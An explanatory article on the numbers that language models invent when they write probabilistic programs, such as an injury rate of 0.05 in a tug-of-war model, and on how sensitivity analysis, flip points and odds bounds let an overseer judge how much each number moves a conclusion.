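# Invented numbers in probabilistic programs written by language models, and how to check them

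## How a language model writes a probabilistic program, and which numbers it has to supply

A probabilistic program is code that describes an uncertain situation. It draws the unknown quantities at random, takes in what someone has observed, and returns probabilities for the rest. Cognitive scientists have long written such programs by hand to model how people reason, one program for each narrow kind of problem. More recently they have used large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, to write the programs. A model can now sometimes write a working program from a few sentences about a canoe race.

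Those sentences rarely contain every number the code needs. A story about an athlete who pulled a muscle won't include how often athletes pull muscles or how much weaker the injury makes them. The program can't run without these values, so the language model writes them. A *supplied number* is a value the model writes that appears in neither the task description nor any data. It is *grounded* if it tracks a real frequency or effect, and *arbitrary* if it could as easily have been different. An overseer, meaning a person or system that checks a model's reasoning before relying on it, needs a way to tell grounded numbers from arbitrary ones.

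### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Dice make a good first example, because nobody has to invent anything about dice. In 2020 Lew, Tessler and colleagues, in *Leveraging Unstructured Statistical Knowledge in a Probabilistic Language of Thought*, described a program that picks a die with 4, 6, 12 or 20 sides, rolls it a few times and adds up the rolls. Suppose there are two rolls and the total came to 7. Which die was it? In plain words the program is:

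```
sides = one of 4, 6, 12, 20, each with probability 1/4
total = sum of two rolls of that die
condition: total is 7
return sides
```

The *prior* is the probability distribution the program assigns to a quantity before using the evidence, here 25% for each die. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observation given a particular value of the unknown. A four-sided die can make 7 in two ways out of 16 (3 then 4, or 4 then 3), and a six-sided die in six out of 36. *Conditioning* restricts the program to the cases in which the observation holds, and the *posterior* is the resulting distribution over dice. Each die's posterior probability is its prior multiplied by its likelihood, divided by the sum of these products for all four dice.

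| Sides | Prior | Likelihood of a total of 7 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 2/16 = 12.5% | 36% |
| 6 | 25% | 6/36 = 16.7% | 48% |
| 12 | 25% | 6/144 = 4.2% | 12% |
| 20 | 25% | 6/400 = 1.5% | 4% |

The products sum to 8.7%. This is the *marginal likelihood*, the probability that the program gives to the observation, averaged over the prior. *Rejection sampling*, the most basic way to compute a posterior, runs the program many times, discards every run that contradicts the observation, and counts the rest. The marginal likelihood is the fraction of runs it keeps, on average. Out of a thousand runs, about 87 would total 7, and the die would have six sides in about 42 of those.

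Every number in the dice program comes from the description of the game or the shape of the dice. Lew and colleagues used the example to show how quickly that stops being true. If the die becomes a shop, the rolls become purchases and the total becomes the sum on the receipt, the code keeps nearly the same form, but it now requires information about what shops sell and what things cost. They still wrote the program by hand. Where it needed a word, such as the name of a shop or an item, it called XLNet, an early language model. Where it needed a price, it drew from a distribution fitted to the dollar amounts that appear next to that item in a database of scraped web text. Those amounts may be wrong, but a reader can check the text they came from. The number of purchases was not based on any such data. It follows a Poisson distribution (a standard distribution for counts) with mean 3, the same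 setting as the number of rolls in the dice program.

In *From Word Models to World Models*, Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023) used Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model of the time, to translate English sentences into conditions and questions for a human-written program about a tug-of-war tournament. Each player has a hidden strength, drawn from a bell curve with mean 50 and standard deviation 20, and a laziness between 0 and 1 that sets how often the player slacks off. The paper describes 50 and 20 as arbitrary choices. After Josh has beaten Lio and Alex, separately and then as a pair, the program gives a newcomer a 23.9% chance of beating Josh. This figure comes from a thousand simulations, so its sampling error alone is more than a percentage point, and it also depends on the two arbitrary parameters.

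Codex also had to choose numbers, such as a probability for the claim that Josh has a propensity to slack off. Wong and colleagues call that choice arbitrary and say it has no correct answer, though they judge Codex's choices reasonable for the wording. Codex translated "pretty strong" as a strength above 60, "real slackers" as a laziness above 0.9, and "several of the faculty" as three or more.

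### From a story to a program

Two years later, in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) had a language model write nearly everything, with a new program for each short story about sports. They built the system, which they call a Model Synthesis Architecture (MSA), as a theory of how people think, and scored it on how closely its answers matched people's. The language model was Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model from Meta, and they expect stronger models to write better programs.

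Each task gives background about the sport, a list of observations, and a set of questions, such as how strong an athlete is or who would win another match. In one story, Kay beats Avery at tug-of-war but pulls a shoulder muscle, which limits how hard Kay can pull from then on. A volunteer wrote in the injury after the researchers asked for a new detail that would change a prediction. The system handles this story in five steps.

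1. **Parsing.** The language model turns each observation and each question into a line of code. Kay's line is a condition with two parts: Kay pulled a shoulder muscle in match 1, and Kay beat Avery in match 1. The functions that these lines refer to do not exist yet. They are placeholders for the finished program to define.

2. **Background knowledge in prose.** The model writes out, in English, which variables matter and how they affect one another. For Kay's story it wrote that a pulled shoulder muscle is rare for any given athlete and match, that it makes the athlete pull less hard in later matches, and that effort acts as a multiplier on strength.

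3. **Dependencies.** Together with the prose, the model lists which variable depends on which. Pulling strength in a match depends on intrinsic strength, on effort and on any earlier injury. The researchers added this list because they found that the code then followed the prose more faithfully. The model produces eight versions of prose and list, a further prompt has it score them, and the best version goes forward.

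4. **Code.** The model writes one program that defines all the placeholders, with the sentences of the prose as comments between the lines. The language is WebPPL, which, as the textbook chapter *Models, simulation, and degrees of belief* explains, takes a subset of JavaScript and adds random operations. The tutorial *Introduction to WebPPL* describes the two that matter most here: `flip(0.6)` tosses a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6, and `gaussian` draws a number from a bell curve with a given mean and spread.

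5. **Inference.** Rejection sampling produces the answers, from 1,000 accepted runs per program for most stories and 500 for those with volunteers' details. The smaller budget reflects cost. If an injury has a probability of 0.05, conditioning on it discards about nineteen runs in twenty before the match results have ruled out any.

The pipeline does almost all of its scoring before the model writes any numbers. In Kay's story, the highest-scoring prose has the words "rare" and "less hard" where the program will need numbers. Once the model has written those numbers, the only remaining test is whether the program compiles and returns answers to the questions. In theory, Wong and colleagues define a program's quality more broadly, as a trade-off between the amount of computation it requires and its expected accuracy, but the version they ran uses the yes-or-no test and keeps the first program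 that passes.

A muscle-pull rate of 0.05 passes this check, and so would 0.01 or 0.3, because a number fails only if it breaks the run. If the language model had written a rate of zero for an injury that the story reports, the sampler would have discarded every run and returned nothing. No step compares the numbers with anything outside the program. Sampling does not correct a bad value either. With 500 runs, the sampling error on a probability is at most about two percentage points, so the numbers the language model supplied determine the answer fairly precisely.

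### The kinds of number in the code

The published excerpts contain enough numbers to classify. The table also includes two values from the 2023 tug-of-war work, because the 2025 excerpts mostly show variable names instead of numbers for spreads and thresholds.

| Kind | What the number sets | Value | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Chance that an athlete pulls a shoulder muscle in a match | 0.05 | MSA, tug-of-war |
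| Effect size | Pulling strength after that injury | × 0.7 | MSA, tug-of-war |
| Effect size | Pulling strength after an energy drink | × 1.3 | MSA, tug-of-war |
| Conditional probability | Weight on low effort for strong, middling and weak athletes | 0.05, 0.2, 0.8 | MSA, canoe racing |
| Spread | Standard deviation of strength around a mean of 50 | 20 | 2023 program, written by hand |
| Threshold | Strength that counts as "pretty strong" | above 60 | 2023 translation by Codex |

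A **base rate** is how often an event happens, before taking into account anything about the particular case. Here the model wrote 0.05 in the code for the word "rare" in the prose, but 0.01 or 0.001 would also fit that word.

**Effect sizes** set how much one thing changes another. An athlete with an earlier shoulder injury pulls at exactly 70% of full strength, whether the muscle is sore or torn. In a different story, the energy drink raises pulling strength by 30%. Both changes are 30%, which may be a coincidence. The model may also default to a round 30% whenever a sentence calls for a noticeable change, but two excerpts are too few to tell.

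The canoe-racing program has the clearest example of a **conditional probability**, a probability that depends on the value of something else. In the background they supplied, the researchers mentioned only that effort modulates strength. The language model wrote in prose that effort is "somewhat contingent" on strength, since stronger athletes are probably more inclined to try hard. In the code, it set the weight on low effort to 0.05 for strong athletes and 0.8 for weak ones, a sixteenfold difference that few readers would infer from "somewhat".

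**Spreads** set how much people or occasions differ. In the 2023 program, strength has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, and changing the standard deviation can change who wins. If a team's pull is the sum of its members' strengths, two average players pull 100 and beat a solo player two standard deviations above the mean, who pulls 90. With a standard deviation of 30, the solo player pulls 110 and wins. The canoe program instead draws each athlete from a weak, average or strong group and then varies their strength around the group's typical value, so it needs a probability and a typical strength for each group.

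**Thresholds** turn a vague word into a yes-or-no condition. On the 2023 scale, a strength above 60 covers the strongest 31% of players, and a laziness above 0.9 covers the laziest 10%. In one of the canoe stories, a volunteer wrote that Quinn was a newcomer, and the code defines an inexperienced racer as anyone whose effort and strength are both below set thresholds. Conditioning on Quinn's inexperience therefore makes it certain that Quinn is weak and not trying, although the prose described Quinn as only "probably" weak.

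The model can supply a number without writing any digits. For a biathlon story, it wrote that a team's score is its skiing speed plus its shooting accuracy, weighted equally. This is a one-to-one weighting, and its effect depends on the units the program uses for speed. An overseer who searched the code for numerals would miss it. Some numerals that do appear in the code are only unit conversions. For example, the tug-of-war program divides effort by 100 because the model's prose describes effort as a percentage multiplier on strength.

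### Distributions and bare constants

Most of the numbers the language model supplies are fixed, even though the programs are full of randomness. Whether Kay gets injured is random, but the injury rate is fixed at 0.05. Kay's strength follows a distribution whose mean and spread are constants. The multipliers 0.7 and 1.3 are also constants.

The difference matters because conditioning updates only the quantities that the program draws at random. If Kay keeps winning, the posterior for Kay's strength moves up. If the story reported five pulled muscles in one afternoon, a spectator would start to think that tug-of-war is harder on shoulders than expected, or that the ground was slippery. But the program would still use a rate of 0.05 for the next match, because that rate is a constant.

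A programmer can change this by giving the rate its own prior, such as a range from 0.01 to 0.2, and letting the observed injuries narrow it down. The programmer still has to supply the two ends of the range, but the evidence in the story can now correct a poor starting guess. The excerpts from the tug-of-war and canoe programs don't do this for injuries, energy drinks or low effort.

### Where a number might come from

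Some of the supplied numbers have no fact to match. Strength in the 2023 program has no unit, so doubling the mean, the spread and the threshold of 60 together would leave every prediction about winners unchanged, provided that laziness removes a fixed share of a player's strength. The choice of scale is arbitrary but harmless, like the choice between metres and feet. The ratio of spread to mean can be wrong, however, because choosing it means making a claim about how much real people differ.

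The injury numbers do describe measurable facts. Someone could count shoulder injuries at tug-of-war competitions, or put a force gauge on the rope and test athletes before and after an injury. Calling 0.05 grounded means claiming that it depends on such facts, so the language model would have written a different number if the true rate were one in a thousand. That may be so, since its training text presumably includes a good deal about sports injuries. But the model may instead tend to write 0.05 for any rare event, whether a pulled muscle or a burst tyre, and a reader can't tell which explanation is right from the number alone.

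The prompt is another candidate. At every stage it gives Llama worked examples, each with a story, its prose and a complete program. For a tug-of-war story, the examples come from other sports, including canoe racing, biathlon and synchronised diving. For the stories with volunteers' details, the researchers extended the examples to include extra observations of the same general type. Wong and colleagues report that the examples often influenced the generated programs too strongly, so the programs varied too little. The system rearranged pieces from the examples well but was poor at inventing new ones. It could not properly handle an injury that affects only later matches until the examples included a way to express the order of events.

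If the examples shaped the structure that much, they may also have shaped the numbers. A rate of 0.05 or a multiplier of 0.7 could have come straight from a program that a researcher wrote about divers. Another result is consistent with this. The researchers gave people and the system the same match results twice, once with a detailed description of the sport and once with a bare one. In canoe racing, people's answers shifted noticeably between the two versions, presumably because they filled the gaps in their own ways, while the system's answers hardly changed. The examples are an obvious possible reason the system filled the gaps the same way each time, but a language model with firm habits of its own would produce the same pattern. The paper does not trace individual values to their origin. Comparing the generated programs with the example files, which are in the project's public repository,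 could settle at least part of the question.

### What the code shows an overseer

The program is easier to inspect than a language model's direct answer. When a model only states that Avery will probably win the rematch, any assumption it made about shoulder injuries is somewhere in billions of weights that nobody can read. In the program, that assumption has its own line, under a comment explaining its purpose. An overseer who thinks 0.05 is too high can change it to 0.01 and rerun the code to update every answer that depends on that number.

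The overseer can also work out what a number implies before accepting it, which isn't possible with a word like "rare". If four athletes each compete in three matches, there are twelve chances of injury. At a rate of 0.05 per athlete per match, the probability that at least one of them pulls a shoulder muscle is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Someone who has watched amateur tug-of-war can judge whether that is plausible.

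Having prose and code side by side also lets a careful reader catch places where the two disagree, even without knowing anything about canoes. Wong and colleagues read the programs and found cases in which, in the prose, the result depended on a team's average speed, but the code contained no average.

It is harder to judge whether 0.05 is a good number, because the program contains no evidence for or against it. The comment above the line repeats that the injury is rare, but gives no source or range and doesn't indicate whether the language model would have written the same value on a second attempt. Translating the prose into code also removes its many hedges, such as "probably" and "somewhat", which have no equivalent in the constants. An overseer who reads every line will know exactly what the program assumes about shoulders, but will have to look elsewhere to check whether it is true.

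## How far a single number moves the conclusion

An overseer who can't tell whether 0.05 is the right injury rate can still change it and measure how far the answer moves. This is *sensitivity analysis*. Its simplest form, one-way analysis, varies one number and keeps the others fixed (Kjærulff and van der Gaag, 2000, *Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient*).

### An injury nobody saw

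The following example simplifies the published tug-of-war program. In Kay's story, the injury is known, and the program computes the winner from strength, effort and a multiplier of 0.7. In this example, the athlete may or may not be injured, and the match result is the only evidence. The prior probability of injury, p, is 0.05. An injured athlete loses a match with probability 0.8, and a healthy one with probability 0.3. Both loss probabilities are assumed, to keep the arithmetic short.

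```
injured = true with probability 0.05
lost = true with probability 0.8 if injured, 0.3 if not
condition: lost
return injured
```

Of 1,000 such athletes, 50 are injured, and 40 of those lose. Of the 950 healthy ones, 285 lose. So 40 of the 325 losers are injured, which gives a posterior of 12.3% and the verdict "probably not injured".

With p = 0.01 the posterior is 2.6%, and with p = 0.20 it is 40%. This fifteenfold range matters to anyone who needs the probability itself, but the verdict is the same at all three rates. It changes only when injured losers outnumber healthy ones, which happens when 0.8p > 0.3(1 − p), or p > 0.273. This threshold is the *flip point*, the value of a supplied number at which the verdict changes. An injury is not rare if more than a quarter of athletes have it, so an overseer can accept this verdict without knowing whether the true rate is 0.05 or 0.01.

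The flip point also depends on the verdict's threshold. Suppose a coach rests any athlete whose chance of injury is at least 10%. After one loss, the posterior reaches 10% at p = 0.04. The coach rests the athlete if the language model wrote 0.05 and plays them if it wrote 0.03, and an overseer has no obvious way to choose between the two values.

The other two numbers need the same check. Raising the injured athlete's chance of losing from 0.8 to 1 lifts the posterior probability of injury only to 14.9%, so no value of that number makes injury more likely than not. The healthy athlete's chance of losing would have to fall from 0.3 to 0.042 to do that.

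### Two more losses

People often respond to worries about priors by saying that evidence eventually outweighs them. We can test this by supposing that the athlete keeps losing and that the matches are independent given whether the athlete is injured.

| Losses in a row | Posterior, p = 0.01 | Posterior, p = 0.05 | Posterior, p = 0.20 | Flip point for p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 5% | 20% | 0.5 |
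| 1 | 2.6% | 12.3% | 40% | 0.273 |
| 2 | 6.7% | 27.2% | 64% | 0.123 |
| 3 | 16.1% | 49.95% | 82.6% | 0.0501 |
| 5 | 57.7% | 87.7% | 97.1% | 0.007 |
| 10 | 99.5% | 99.9% | 99.98% | 0.00005 |

After ten losses the reply is right, because all three rates give nearly the same answer. But the first few losses widen the gap between the answers from the low and high rates, from 19 percentage points at the start to 66 after three losses. The gap doesn't fall below its starting size until the seventh loss, and a short story about a tournament rarely covers seven matches by one athlete.

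In the three-loss row, the posterior is 0.4995 at p = 0.05, and the verdict changes from "probably not injured" to "probably injured" at p = 0.0501. The verdict therefore depends on the third significant digit of a number the language model supplied. With only 500 accepted runs, the sampler can't reliably distinguish this posterior from 0.5 either, and would return "probably injured" on nearly half of all attempts.

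The pattern can be explained using *odds*, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. A prior of 0.05 means odds of 1 to 19. Each loss multiplies the odds of injury by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67, so three losses multiply them by about 18.96 and make them almost exactly even. The tie is this close because of the values in the example, but for any injury rate below one half, some number of losses brings the odds within a factor of 1.64 of even.

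The prior stays in this product however much evidence is added. The odds at p = 0.20 are 24.75 times the odds at p = 0.01, both before the first match and after the tenth. The factor stops mattering only because odds of 180 to 1 and 4,500 to 1 both mean "almost certainly".

Real records also include wins, which slow this down. The injured athlete in the example wins one match in five, so a typical record over five matches is four losses and one win. That record gives posteriors of 13%, 43% and 78% at the three rates.

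### The sensitivity function

The whole relation between a supplied probability and a conclusion has a simple form. The probability of any outcome is a sum of products, one for each way the random draws can turn out. Each product contains p once, 1 − p once, or neither, so the sum is a straight-line function of p. In the example, the probability that the athlete is injured and loses is 0.8p. The probability that the athlete loses is 0.8p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.5p. Dividing the first by the second gives the posterior:

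f(p) = 0.8p / (0.3 + 0.5p)

This is the *sensitivity function* for the injury rate. Castillo and colleagues showed in 1997 that the same form, (ax + b)/(cx + d), holds for any single probability x in a Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is in effect a probabilistic program without loops, in which each variable has a table of probabilities for every combination of values of the variables it depends on. Van der Gaag and Renooij (2001) note in *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks* that three constants are enough to fix the function, since dividing the top and bottom by one of the four turns that one into 1. An overseer with exact answers at three different injury rates can therefore draw the entire curve and find the flip point without running the program again.

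The slope of the curve, 0.24/(0.3 + 0.5p)², measures how fast the conclusion moves. At p = 0.05 the slope is 2.27, so raising the rate by one percentage point raises the posterior by a little over two percentage points. After three losses, the slope at p = 0.05 is 5.26. For comparison, *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) gives an example of a small network with a disease and two medical tests, where the slopes for the two test probabilities are 0.015 and 0.060.

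Software often reports this slope as a number's sensitivity, but it describes only the effect of small changes. Renooij and van der Gaag (2005), in *Exploiting Evidence-dependent Sensitivity Bounds*, warn that it may not be enough for larger changes, because the curve is usually a piece of a hyperbola. In the three-loss case, which is extreme, a straight line with slope 5.26 predicts a posterior of 129% at p = 0.20, where the true value is 83%. An overseer may be unsure of an injury rate by a factor of four or more, so the flip point is more useful than the slope.

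### A limit that holds for every network

Chan and Darwiche (2002), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, asked how far one probability can move a conclusion when nothing else about the network is known. Let q be the probability of the conclusion given the evidence, and p the supplied probability of some yes-or-no variable. They proved that the slope can never exceed

q(1 − q) / (p(1 − p))

The bound is large when p is close to 0 or 1 and q is not, as with a rare injury and an open verdict. At p = 0.05 and q = 0.4995, the formula gives 5.26, which is also the actual slope.

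Adding up the slope bound over many small steps gives a limit on changes of any size. If O is the odds before the change and O′ the odds after it, then

|ln O′(conclusion) − ln O(conclusion)| ≤ |ln O′(number) − ln O(number)|

The log-odds of the conclusion can't move further than the log-odds of the number. Raising the injury rate from 0.05 to 0.20 takes its odds from 1/19 to 1/4, a factor of 4.75. The odds of injury after one loss rise by the same factor, from 0.140 to 0.667. The factors match because the number is the prior probability of the event in question, and Chan and Darwiche show that the limit is always exact in that case. For other numbers, the conclusion can move less than the limit allows. Raising the injured athlete's chance of losing from 0.8 to 0.9 multiplies that number's odds by 2.25 but the odds of injury by only 1.125.

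An overseer can use the limit without rerunning anything. After one loss, the odds of injury must grow by a factor of 7.125 to become even. Changing the healthy athlete's 0.3 therefore can't flip the verdict unless the change multiplies or divides that number's odds by at least 7.125, so the verdict stays the same for every value between 0.057 and 0.753. The verdict actually flips at 0.042, which is outside that range, as the limit requires.

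The more settled a conclusion is, the more a supplied number can change without moving it much. Suppose an overseer will tolerate a shift of five percentage points. If the conclusion stands at 90%, a supplied value of 0.05 can be anywhere from 0.032 to 0.077, and the shift is guaranteed to stay within that limit. If the conclusion stands at 60%, the guaranteed range shrinks to between 0.041 and 0.061.

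Chan and Darwiche use the example of a fire-alarm network that gives a 25% probability of fire when there is smoke but no report of people leaving the building. Their software, SamIam, found five single changes that would each raise this to 50%. One raises the prior probability of fire from 0.01 to 0.03, and another lowers the probability of smoke without a fire from 0.01 to 0.003. Chan and Darwiche dismiss the other three as not sensible, including one that sets the chance that someone has tampered with the alarm to 80%. Software can find these changes, but someone who knows about buildings has to decide which are believable.

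### Numbers outside the formula

Programs written by language models contain many numbers that these results don't cover, including any that are used more than once. In the example, the same 0.3 applies in every match, so after three losses it enters the calculation as 0.3³. The sensitivity function for that number is then a ratio of cubics, and the limit has to allow for each use. Lowering 0.3 to 0.2 divides the number's own odds by 1.71 but multiplies the odds of injury by 3.375, about twice the single-use limit. The limit for three uses is 1.71 cubed, or 5.04. A line of code that runs for every match in the story can magnify an error in this way.

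Reuse also explains why, after three losses, the conclusion is sensitive to small changes in any of the numbers. It flips if the injured athlete's 0.8 rises to 0.8005 or the healthy athlete's 0.3 drops to 0.2998.

Effect sizes and spreads aren't probabilities, so they have no odds. The published program multiplies an injured athlete's pull by 0.7 and compares pulls. An athlete of strength 70 who tries fully pulls 49 when injured and loses to a healthy opponent who pulls 50. With a multiplier of 0.72, the injured athlete pulls 50.4 and wins. Averaging over random strengths smooths this jump, but the curve relating the conclusion to the multiplier needn't be a ratio of two straight lines.

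*Automated Sensitivity Analysis for Probabilistic Loops* (Moosbrugger, Müllner and Kovács, 2023) shows how to derive exact slopes automatically for programs that loop without a fixed end. Most earlier automated work covered loop-free programs such as Bayesian networks. The method's basic guarantee requires every variable in an if-condition to have finitely many possible values. A tug-of-war program that compares two continuous pulls doesn't meet that condition, so an overseer mostly has to change the number and run the code again.

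### What noise does to diagnostic networks

Builders of medical belief networks faced the problem of invented numbers decades before language models. Doctors had to estimate hundreds of probabilities, and critics doubted that anyone could do so accurately enough. In *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities*, Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues (1996) added noise to the probabilities and found that even large amounts reduced diagnostic performance only modestly.

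Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (1996) ran the noise experiment in *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?* on three networks for liver and bile disease, with 42, 146 and 245 variables. They generated artificial patients from a larger network, so they knew which diseases each patient had. Then they converted probabilities to base-10 log-odds, added random noise from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, 2 or 3, and converted them back. Even at the smallest setting, noise of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the odds by ten, which turns a probability of 0.05 into 0.34 or 0.005.

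Henrion and colleagues scored each network by the average probability it gave to the true diagnosis. With every finding available and no noise, that average was 0.978. Adding noise to any of the numbers lowered the score, and noise in the links, the probabilities that a disease causes a finding, lowered it most. Noise in the disease priors had less effect, although the score fell sharply at the highest noise setting. They concluded that getting the diseases, findings and connections right matters much more than having precise numbers.

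The paper attributes its result to many of the correct posteriors being close to 0 or 1, where even large changes in odds barely change the probability, so the result doesn't necessarily extend to posteriors nearer the middle. An average score also hides errors that cancel. Suppose the true probability of a disease is 0.7. A system that always answers 0.7 scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average. A system that answers 1 half the time and 0.4 the other half gets the same average score, but it wrongly judges the disease unlikely for half the patients.

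In *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities* (2001), Kipersztok and Wang also objected to the average and proposed checking whether the most probable causes keep their order. In preliminary tests on three networks for diagnosing faults in aircraft systems, they found that some were more sensitive than people had believed.

The most thorough reply came much later, in Onisko and Druzdzel's *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters* (2024). They repeated the experiment on Hepar II, a network of 70 variables covering 11 liver diseases, using the records of 699 real patients. The average probability of the true diagnosis rose with noise, probably because noise tends to raise the low priors of rare diseases. For individual patients, however, the order of the most likely diseases changed. They then counted correct diagnoses on Hepar II and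 seven smaller medical networks. Accuracy fell with noise in all eight, but very little while the standard deviation stayed below about 0.2. At 0.2, a change of one standard deviation moves a probability of 0.05 to 0.032 or 0.077.

They also tested systematic errors. Overconfident noise, which pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1, did the least harm, while underconfident noise, which pulls them towards the middle, did the most.

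In an earlier paper, *Impact of Quality of Bayesian Network Parameters on Accuracy of Medical Diagnostic Systems* (2011), the same two researchers rounded Hepar II's probabilities to coarser and coarser steps. Coarse rounding turns small probabilities into zeros, and no evidence can raise a probability of zero. So they also ran versions with a tiny positive number in place of each zero created by rounding.

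| Probabilities rounded to steps of | Correct diagnoses, zeros left in | Correct diagnoses, zeros replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| 0.1 | 29.5% | 58.2% |
| 0.2 | 21.9% | 57.5% |
| 0.5 | 10.0% | 51.5% |
| 1 | 16.1% | 47.9% |

Rounding to the nearest tenth lowers accuracy by about one point if the zeros are removed and by about thirty if they are kept. In the last row, where every probability is almost 0 or almost 1, the network loses nearly twelve points but keeps four fifths of its accuracy. Onisko and Druzdzel call the effect of rounding minimal once the zeros are removed. That fits the upper rows, but the loss in the last row isn't minimal for a patient.

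Ng had reported that slight changes to the numbers in Pathfinder, an expert system for pathology, seemed to damage its performance badly. In the follow-up, *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder* (1991), Ng left every probability of exactly 0 or 1 unchanged. On the log-odds scale, changing a probability from one in a million to zero is an infinitely large step.

### From liver disease to tug-of-war

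Part of the reassurance does carry over. The Model Synthesis Architecture scores its descriptions of what depends on what and leaves only the numbers unchecked, which helps if structure matters more than numerical precision. A verdict with a distant flip point, such as the one-loss verdict, is as safe in a program about athletes as in one about livers.

Chan and Darwiche trace the robustness of the medical networks mainly to conclusions that were already at 90% or above. Hospitals reach that level with blood tests and biopsies, but a story with three match results often leaves the conclusion somewhere in the middle, where the same error in the odds moves the probability furthest. Henrion and colleagues' measure gives an expected error of zero at exactly 50%, because upward and downward noise cancel over many patients. An overseer with a single story gets only one draw of the noise, so at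 50% any error determines which side of the line the verdict falls on.

Errors in a large network are also more likely to offset one another. When twenty findings each contribute a separate number, some will be too high and others too low. In the injury example, the evidence from every match uses the same two numbers, 0.8 and 0.3, so an error in either moves the conclusion in the same direction each time.

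A language model's errors may also differ in kind from the noise in these experiments, which was mostly random. A model might write 0.05 for any event it describes as rare. If the true rate is one in a thousand, this multiplies the odds by 53, an error of 1.7 standard deviations even at the 1996 experiment's lowest noise setting, which was already severe. After three losses, the posterior would be 50% instead of 1.9%. The error also moves the probability towards the middle of the range, the direction that reduced accuracy most in Onisko and Druzdzel's tests.

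Henrion and colleagues add that programs which predict may be more sensitive to their numbers than programs which diagnose, and many questions in the sports stories are predictions. In the injury example, however, the prediction is less sensitive than the diagnosis. After three losses, the chance of losing the next match is 38% with an injury rate of p = 0.01 and 71% with p = 0.20, a range half as wide as that of the probability of injury. But the chance of another loss still passes 50% at p = 0.034, so the program predicts a loss with p = 0.05 but not with p = 0.03.

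An overseer can calculate a flip point for every number in a small program, one at a time. This misses cases where several numbers are each slightly wrong in the same direction. The overseer also has to judge which values are plausible. That is easy after one loss, because the injury rate would have to be more than five times what the language model wrote to change the conclusion. After three losses, the overseer would need to know the rate to within a fraction of a percentage point.

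## Varying all the numbers at once

An overseer who checks one number at a time assumes that the others are right, although the language model supplied them all in the same way. Suppose the overseer in the injury example can only place each number within a range: 0.01 to 0.20 for the injury rate, 0.6 to 0.95 for an injured athlete's chance of losing, and 0.2 to 0.5 for a healthy athlete's. The first three rows of the table each vary one number and leave the others at 0.05, 0.8 or 0.3. The last row varies all three.

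| What varies | Probability of injury after one loss | After three losses |
|---|---|---|
| Injury rate | 2.6% to 40% | 16.1% to 82.6% |
| Chance of losing if injured | 9.5% to 14.3% | 29.6% to 62.6% |
| Chance of losing if healthy | 7.8% to 17.4% | 17.7% to 77.1% |
| All three | 1.2% to 54.3% | 1.7% to 96.4% |

After one loss, changing any one of the three numbers leaves the posterior at or below 40%, so checking them one at a time would support the verdict "probably not injured". Setting all three to the unfavourable ends of their ranges raises the posterior to 54.3%, which changes the verdict to "probably injured".

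The odds of injury after one loss have to grow by a factor of 7.125 to become even. Raising the injury rate to 0.20 multiplies them by 4.75, and lowering the healthy athlete's chance of losing to 0.2 multiplies them by 1.5. Together these two changes give a factor of 7.125, so the posterior is exactly 50%. Also raising the injured athlete's chance of losing to 0.95 multiplies the odds by only about 1.19, but that puts the posterior above 50%.

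The overseer can still use a flip point if it accounts for uncertainty in the other numbers. With both chances of losing set to their worst values, the verdict after one loss changes at an injury rate of 17.4%, compared with 27.3% in the single-number check. Someone who is sure that fewer than one athlete in six is injured can therefore accept the verdict wherever the other two numbers fall within their ranges. After three losses, the same calculation gives a flip point of 0.9%, which is below the injury rate's entire range.

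### The cost of checking every combination

Trying every combination is practical only when a program has few supplied numbers. Three numbers at three levels each take 27 runs, but 15 numbers take 3¹⁵, or about 14.3 million, which is 166 days at one second per run. Checking the same 15 numbers one at a time takes 31 runs.

If every supplied number is a probability that the calculation uses only once, the sensitivity function rises or falls steadily across each number's range. The highest and lowest posteriors must then lie at corners, where every number is at one end of its range, so the overseer needs to run the program only at the corners. Fifteen numbers give 2¹⁵, or 32,768, corners. If the overseer also knows whether raising each number raises or lowers the posterior, two runs are enough, as in the injury example.

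Checking only the corners fails when increasing a number raises the result in one part of its range and lowers it in another. After one loss and one win, a healthy athlete's chance of losing, b, enters the calculation as b(1 − b), which is largest at b = 0.5. If b ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, the probability of injury would be lowest at b = 0.5, and a check of the corners would miss it.

### Random combinations

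The overseer can instead draw all the numbers at random from their ranges, run the program, and repeat, which takes less computation. The number of runs then depends on how many combinations the overseer wants to see, whether the program has three supplied numbers or fifteen.

The overseer can use these runs to rank the numbers by how much of the variation in the conclusion each one causes. In *variance-based* ranking, a number's share is the fraction of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the overseer learned its true value. In the injury example, the shares can be calculated exactly on the log-odds scale, because the contributions of the three numbers add up. Suppose the log-odds of the injury rate and the logarithms of the other two numbers are spread evenly over their ranges. After one loss, the injury rate accounts for 91% of the variance, the healthy athlete's chance of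 losing for 7%, and the injured athlete's for 2%. After three losses, the shares are 52%, 38% and 10%, because the program uses both chances of losing three times but the injury rate only once. In both cases, an overseer with time to look up only one number should choose the injury rate, but after three losses that would remove only about half the variance.

Most programs have no such formula, and numbers can reinforce each other in ways that no single share captures. The overseer then has to estimate the shares from many runs. A common scheme for 15 numbers takes 17 runs for each of perhaps 1,000 random combinations, or 17,000 runs in total. That is many runs for a short story about tug-of-war, but far fewer than 14.3 million.

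Random sampling can easily miss a rare combination. If the three numbers in the injury example vary independently and evenly over their ranges, the verdict after one loss flips in only about one combination in 800. A thousand random draws have a 28% chance of missing all such combinations. This rarity is reassuring if the ranges describe real uncertainty, with every combination about equally plausible. But if the ranges only mark what the overseer can't rule out, the figure of one in 800 comes from the decision to spread the draws evenly, so it is another supplied number.

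### Reporting the whole range

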